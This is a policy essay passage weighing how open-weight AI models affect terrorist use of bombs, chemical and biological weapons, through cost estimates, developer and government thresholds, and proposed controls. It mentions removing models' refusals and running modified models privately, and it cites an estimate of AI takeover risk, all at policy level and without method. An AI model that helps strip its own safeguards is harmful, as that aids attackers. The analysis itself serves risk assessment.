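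In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke draw a similar conclusion from the history of the Islamic State. They argue that AI makes the worst cases more severe but the likely ones only moderately so, although small efficiencies can add up. They describe four phases in how armed groups adopt technology: clumsy experiments, gradual improvement, a breakthrough, and then a contest with the authorities. If AI follows this pattern, poor results so far are weak evidence about later ones. But groups can also lose abilities they have gained. The Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. A chatbot might preserve some of what such people know, but probably not what they never put into words.

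Peter Bergen agrees with the sceptics that fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction was exaggerated after 2001, and he says it helped lead the United States into war in Iraq. Unlike them, he thinks AI and synthetic biology may now be lowering the barriers that made such weapons so hard to build. He finds the current alarm more credible because it comes from the heads of AI companies rather than politicians, but this is a weak reason because executives benefit when people believe their products are powerful. His main new evidence is that an AI program designed 16 harmless viruses, which has little bearing on chemical weapons and none on bombs. He also stresses that many terrorists are well educated, often in engineering, but such people do not belong to the non-expert group.

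### Facts and priorities

Better data would settle some of these disputes. In principle, researchers could find out how often plotters run private models and whether good advice makes them more likely to succeed. They could also find out whether terrorists avoid chemical weapons because such weapons are difficult or because simpler methods already work well for them, though this would be harder.

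Other disputes are about priorities, and both sides argue that focusing on one threat leaves less for others. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin object that money and attention devoted to AI-enabled terrorism are not available for other counter-terrorism work. They also fear that repeated warnings make a danger seem more likely than the evidence justifies. Hadley objects that funders concentrate on the possibility of AI escaping human control while people already use AI for fraud and violence. They could all agree on the size of the uplift and still disagree about how to divide a budget.

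How much weight to give unlikely disasters also depends on values. Byman and Subrahmanian think a small chance of catastrophe justifies sustained vigilance. That argument is strongest for contagious diseases and much weaker for an attack whose toll is limited by how much material the attackers have.

### The argument from scale

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that releasing sufficiently capable open models would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year from biological weapons than if nobody released them and closed models had good safeguards. Greenblatt puts the death toll of COVID-19 at around 30 million, so an extra 0.1% chance per year of a similar pandemic would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. The estimate of 100,000 is higher, presumably because the added chance is somewhat more than 0.1%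 and some pandemics could be much worse.

Greenblatt values each life lost at $1 million to $10 million, a figure that also covers wider economic damage. This puts the annual cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset this, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by 0.1% to 1% more than a closed release of the same models would, and Greenblatt doubts it would. The case against release is therefore strong if only deaths and ordinary economic benefits are considered.

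Greenblatt nevertheless thinks release would probably do more good than harm, because it would reduce the larger danger of AI systems taking over from humans. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and argues that open weights lower it by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. He does not campaign for release, since the deaths are much more certain than the benefit. Anyone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely, or expects governments to handle the danger well, should oppose releasing such models.

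The same method gives very different results for bombs and chemical releases. Suppose plotters worldwide make 1,000 serious attempts a year, each success kills 20 people, and closed chatbots have already raised the chance of success to 2.4%, as in the worked example. The first three rows below use these invented numbers, and the last row gives Greenblatt's estimate for comparison.

| What open-weight models change | Extra successes a year | Extra deaths a year | Cost at Greenblatt's values |
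|---|---|---|---|
| Better information (2.7% succeed) | 3 | 60 | $60 million to $600 million |
| Better information and 500 more attempts | 16.5 | 330 | $330 million to $3.3 billion |
| Better information and help with practical skill (5.4% succeed) | 30 | 600 | $600 million to $6 billion |
| Biological weapons, including pandemics | Not estimated | 100,000 | $100 billion to $1 trillion |

In the first row, it would take almost 1.7 million attempts a year to reach Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths. The benefits needed to offset the harm are correspondingly smaller. Nobody has measured the economic value of open-weight models well. Özcan and colleagues could cite only related figures, such as a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's output. But models that people download millions of times a month probably produce benefits worth more than $600 million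 a year. On these numbers, attacks with conventional death tolls would justify inexpensive precautions but not a ban on open release, since a measure that prevented half of the 60 deaths would be worth $30 million to $300 million a year.

In the second row, better information for existing plotters causes 60 extra deaths, while attempts by 500 newcomers cause 270. A model that encouraged people to attempt attacks could therefore do more harm than one that only informed them. Greenblatt raises a similar concern about biology, where a few well-publicised attacks could inspire imitators, as mass shootings have. However, some of the newcomers might otherwise have used a gun or a car, which would make the net effect on deaths smaller or even negative.

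Irreversibility matters most when the estimate might be badly wrong. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the true toll in the first row is 600 deaths a year instead of 60. If the developer of a closed model noticed and fixed the problem after a year, 600 people would have died. With an open-weight model, the deaths might continue for five years, until other measures caught up, and reach 3,000. Multiplying the 2,400 additional deaths by the one-in-ten chance gives an expected 240, four times the original annual estimate. This is a good reason to demand a wider safety margin for open weights. The calculation assumes that plotters could not switch to another model, which becomes less realistic with every release.

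The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers misuse of hosted models a fairly low-stakes problem, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse first and the developer can then withdraw the model. Developers can't withdraw open-weight models once they are released. Early cases of misuse involving bombs would still be a useful warning, because they could influence later releases and prompt tighter controls elsewhere, but there might be no clear warning of a pandemic before it happened.

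### Where developers set the bar

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that the attackers could not have caused the same harm at the same cost with the tools of 2021. A model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than those tools did. OpenAI uses biological tests as the indicator for the whole category because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology might therefore stay below the threshold.

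The threshold also does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out. In the terms of the worked example, OpenAI named the baseline but not the size of the uplift.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's AI law and the European Union's code of practice. It sets a much lower threshold for harm, which includes any material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

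Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons that have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and another for help with novel ones. The second concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and addresses lesser harms through its usage policy and other work. For models that pass the first threshold, it relies on filters, access controls and intelligence about attackers. It also recommends that developers make a strong argument that theft of the weights would not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Publishing the weights gives everyone the same access as a thief, so a developer following this recommendation would need a similar argument before publishing such a model.

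Tse and colleagues wrote their framework specifically for open weights. They recommend that developers act at lower levels of capability than they would for a closed model, because developers cannot rely on monitoring once the weights are released. The framework lists unacceptable outcomes for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, but not for chemical weapons.

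### Where governments set the bar

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an American government agency, examined open weights at the president's request. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. NTIA chose to monitor open weights rather than restrict them or accept and promote them. It advised the government to gather evidence, decide in advance what would count as a warning sign, and prepare to act.

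This was sensible advice given how little anyone knew, but it depended on the government's ability to follow it. NTIA acknowledged that the United States could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. It also warned that evidence of danger might appear only after developers had built or released the models.

President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the report in January 2025, and in July of that year Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable American rules specifically for open weights. Some monitoring has developed since, mostly of models' hacking skills. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary review of models before release and for classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The next month, American and British government institutes jointly published an assessment of a leading Chinese open-weight model's hacking skills, four days before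 its weights were due to be released. The American institute also has testing agreements with major developers that cover biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which applies to both open and closed models. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, because developers cannot easily monitor an open-weight model after release, the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the companies that build on the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expected full enforcement to begin in mid-2026 and considered it too early to judge the results.

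The International AI Safety Report 2026 sets no threshold of its own. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report found substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to the real-world risk from chemical and biological weapons, given the practical barriers. A government could reasonably cite this finding to justify either waiting or acting early.

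None of the thresholds described here has a category for conventional explosives. The Oklahoma City bombing killed more than three times as many people as the 50 specified in OpenAI's compliance document, yet a similar attack would fall outside all four risks that the document addresses. Companies rely on usage policies, trained refusals and monitoring to try to stop their chatbots from helping with bombs, but an open-weight model loses these protections when someone modifies it and runs it privately. Explosives therefore receive the least scrutiny before release, even though they are the most likely of these weapons to appear in a real plot.

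### Tests before release

Hadley wants developers to try to remove their own models' safeguards and publish the results before they release any weights. Byman and Subrahmanian propose that independent bodies test models for chemical and biological dangers. Testing before release is useful mainly because the developer can still decide not to release the weights. Hadley thinks a competent team could establish in just a few weeks whether a model's refusals can be removed.

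The answer to that question is usually yes, so finding out what the modified version knows is more useful. The developers of Apertus did this for chemical weapons and explosives, and others could do the same cheaply. But such tests need specialists, who are scarce and whom small developers may struggle to pay. Detailed results could also help attackers choose a model, so testers have to withhold some findings.

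Testing a model reduces risk only if a bad result leads to action. Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which developers share a risky model more narrowly until they can show that wider access is safe, which would keep some of the benefits for research. Tiered release works poorly if only one developer adopts it, because another company can publish an equally capable model after hardly any testing. Anthropic gives a similar reason for no longer promising to meet its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't.

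Restrictions would also affect people who gain a lot from open weights. Some research on how models work requires direct access to the weights, and other scientists need them to check developers' claims. Tse and colleagues add that communities in developing regions can study and adapt open models. A country without a large AI company can run an open model under its own laws.

Some of these benefits don't depend on the largest models. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay argued that safety researchers mostly use small open models and have hardly used the largest ones. Greenblatt replied that some do use fairly large models and that more will. If the commenter is right, limits on the largest models would hinder safety research only slightly, but they would also do little to restrict the smaller models that a non-expert group can run at home.

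### Duties on hosting services

Many people who want to use a large open-weight model have to rent access to one. Hadley therefore proposes that companies running modified models at scale check who their customers are, and that the sites distributing such models share responsibility. These duties would restore some of the monitoring that is lost when a developer publishes weights, and would apply to models already in circulation.

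The number of models makes this difficult. Byman and Subrahmanian counted 368,944 text-generation models on Hugging Face on one day in May 2026. Automatic checks could find models that advertise their lack of refusals, but people could easily relabel them. Researchers also use modified models for legitimate work, such as testing what a model knows. Identity checks would discourage users who value their privacy. Services could move to countries without such rules, and the rules would not affect copies on people's own computers. For non-expert groups, this measure would mainly make the more capable models less convenient to use.

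### Filtering the training data

Greenblatt guesses that filtering virology out of the training data, or removing the knowledge after training, might cut the biological risk from an open-weight model to a half or a third. This rough guess assumes that some attackers would put the knowledge back. Nobody has a comparable estimate for chemistry. The main drawback would be a less knowledgeable model for students, chemists and safety officers.

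The same commenter suggested filtering small models first, because customers with demanding work tend to choose large ones and would hardly notice. This approach is well suited to reducing the risk from non-expert groups, since small models are the ones they can run privately. But it would not affect the small unfiltered models already in circulation.

### Controls on materials

Controls on materials work the same way whether a plotter learned from a manual, a friend, a closed chatbot or an open-weight model. Many countries restrict the sale of certain chemicals or ask sellers to report suspicious purchases. For biology, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists similar measures, such as having companies that make DNA to order check both the genetic sequences and the customers. Greenblatt thinks much stricter checks of this kind could remove most of the biological risk at the level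 of capability the essay considers.

The worked example shows why controls on materials are attractive. With an open-weight model, 2.7% of groups succeed. Keeping that model off the market would lower the success rate to 2.4%, the rate with closed chatbots alone. Halving the chance of obtaining materials would lower it to 1.35%, more than four times the reduction. If later models also helped with practical skill, the same control would cut the success rate from 5.4% to 2.7%. The control would also protect people from plotters who never use AI.

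These numbers are based on the assumption that a control can halve the chance, which may be optimistic. Many of the relevant chemicals have ordinary uses in farming, cleaning and industry, so strict rules burden many honest buyers. Plotters may also switch to other materials, or to guns and vehicles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence on how well resilience measures, including checks on buyers, work against AI-related risks.

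Byman and Subrahmanian suggest that governments could use AI to spot suspicious purchases, but they warn about false alarms. If ten of a million buyers were plotters, and a system correctly classified 99% of both plotters and innocent buyers, it would flag all or nearly all of the plotters, along with about 10,000 innocent people. Police could not investigate everyone thoroughly, and many of the innocent people would resent being suspects. A shopkeeper's report of something odd might be more useful than the system's flag, and it would intrude much less on other buyers' privacy.
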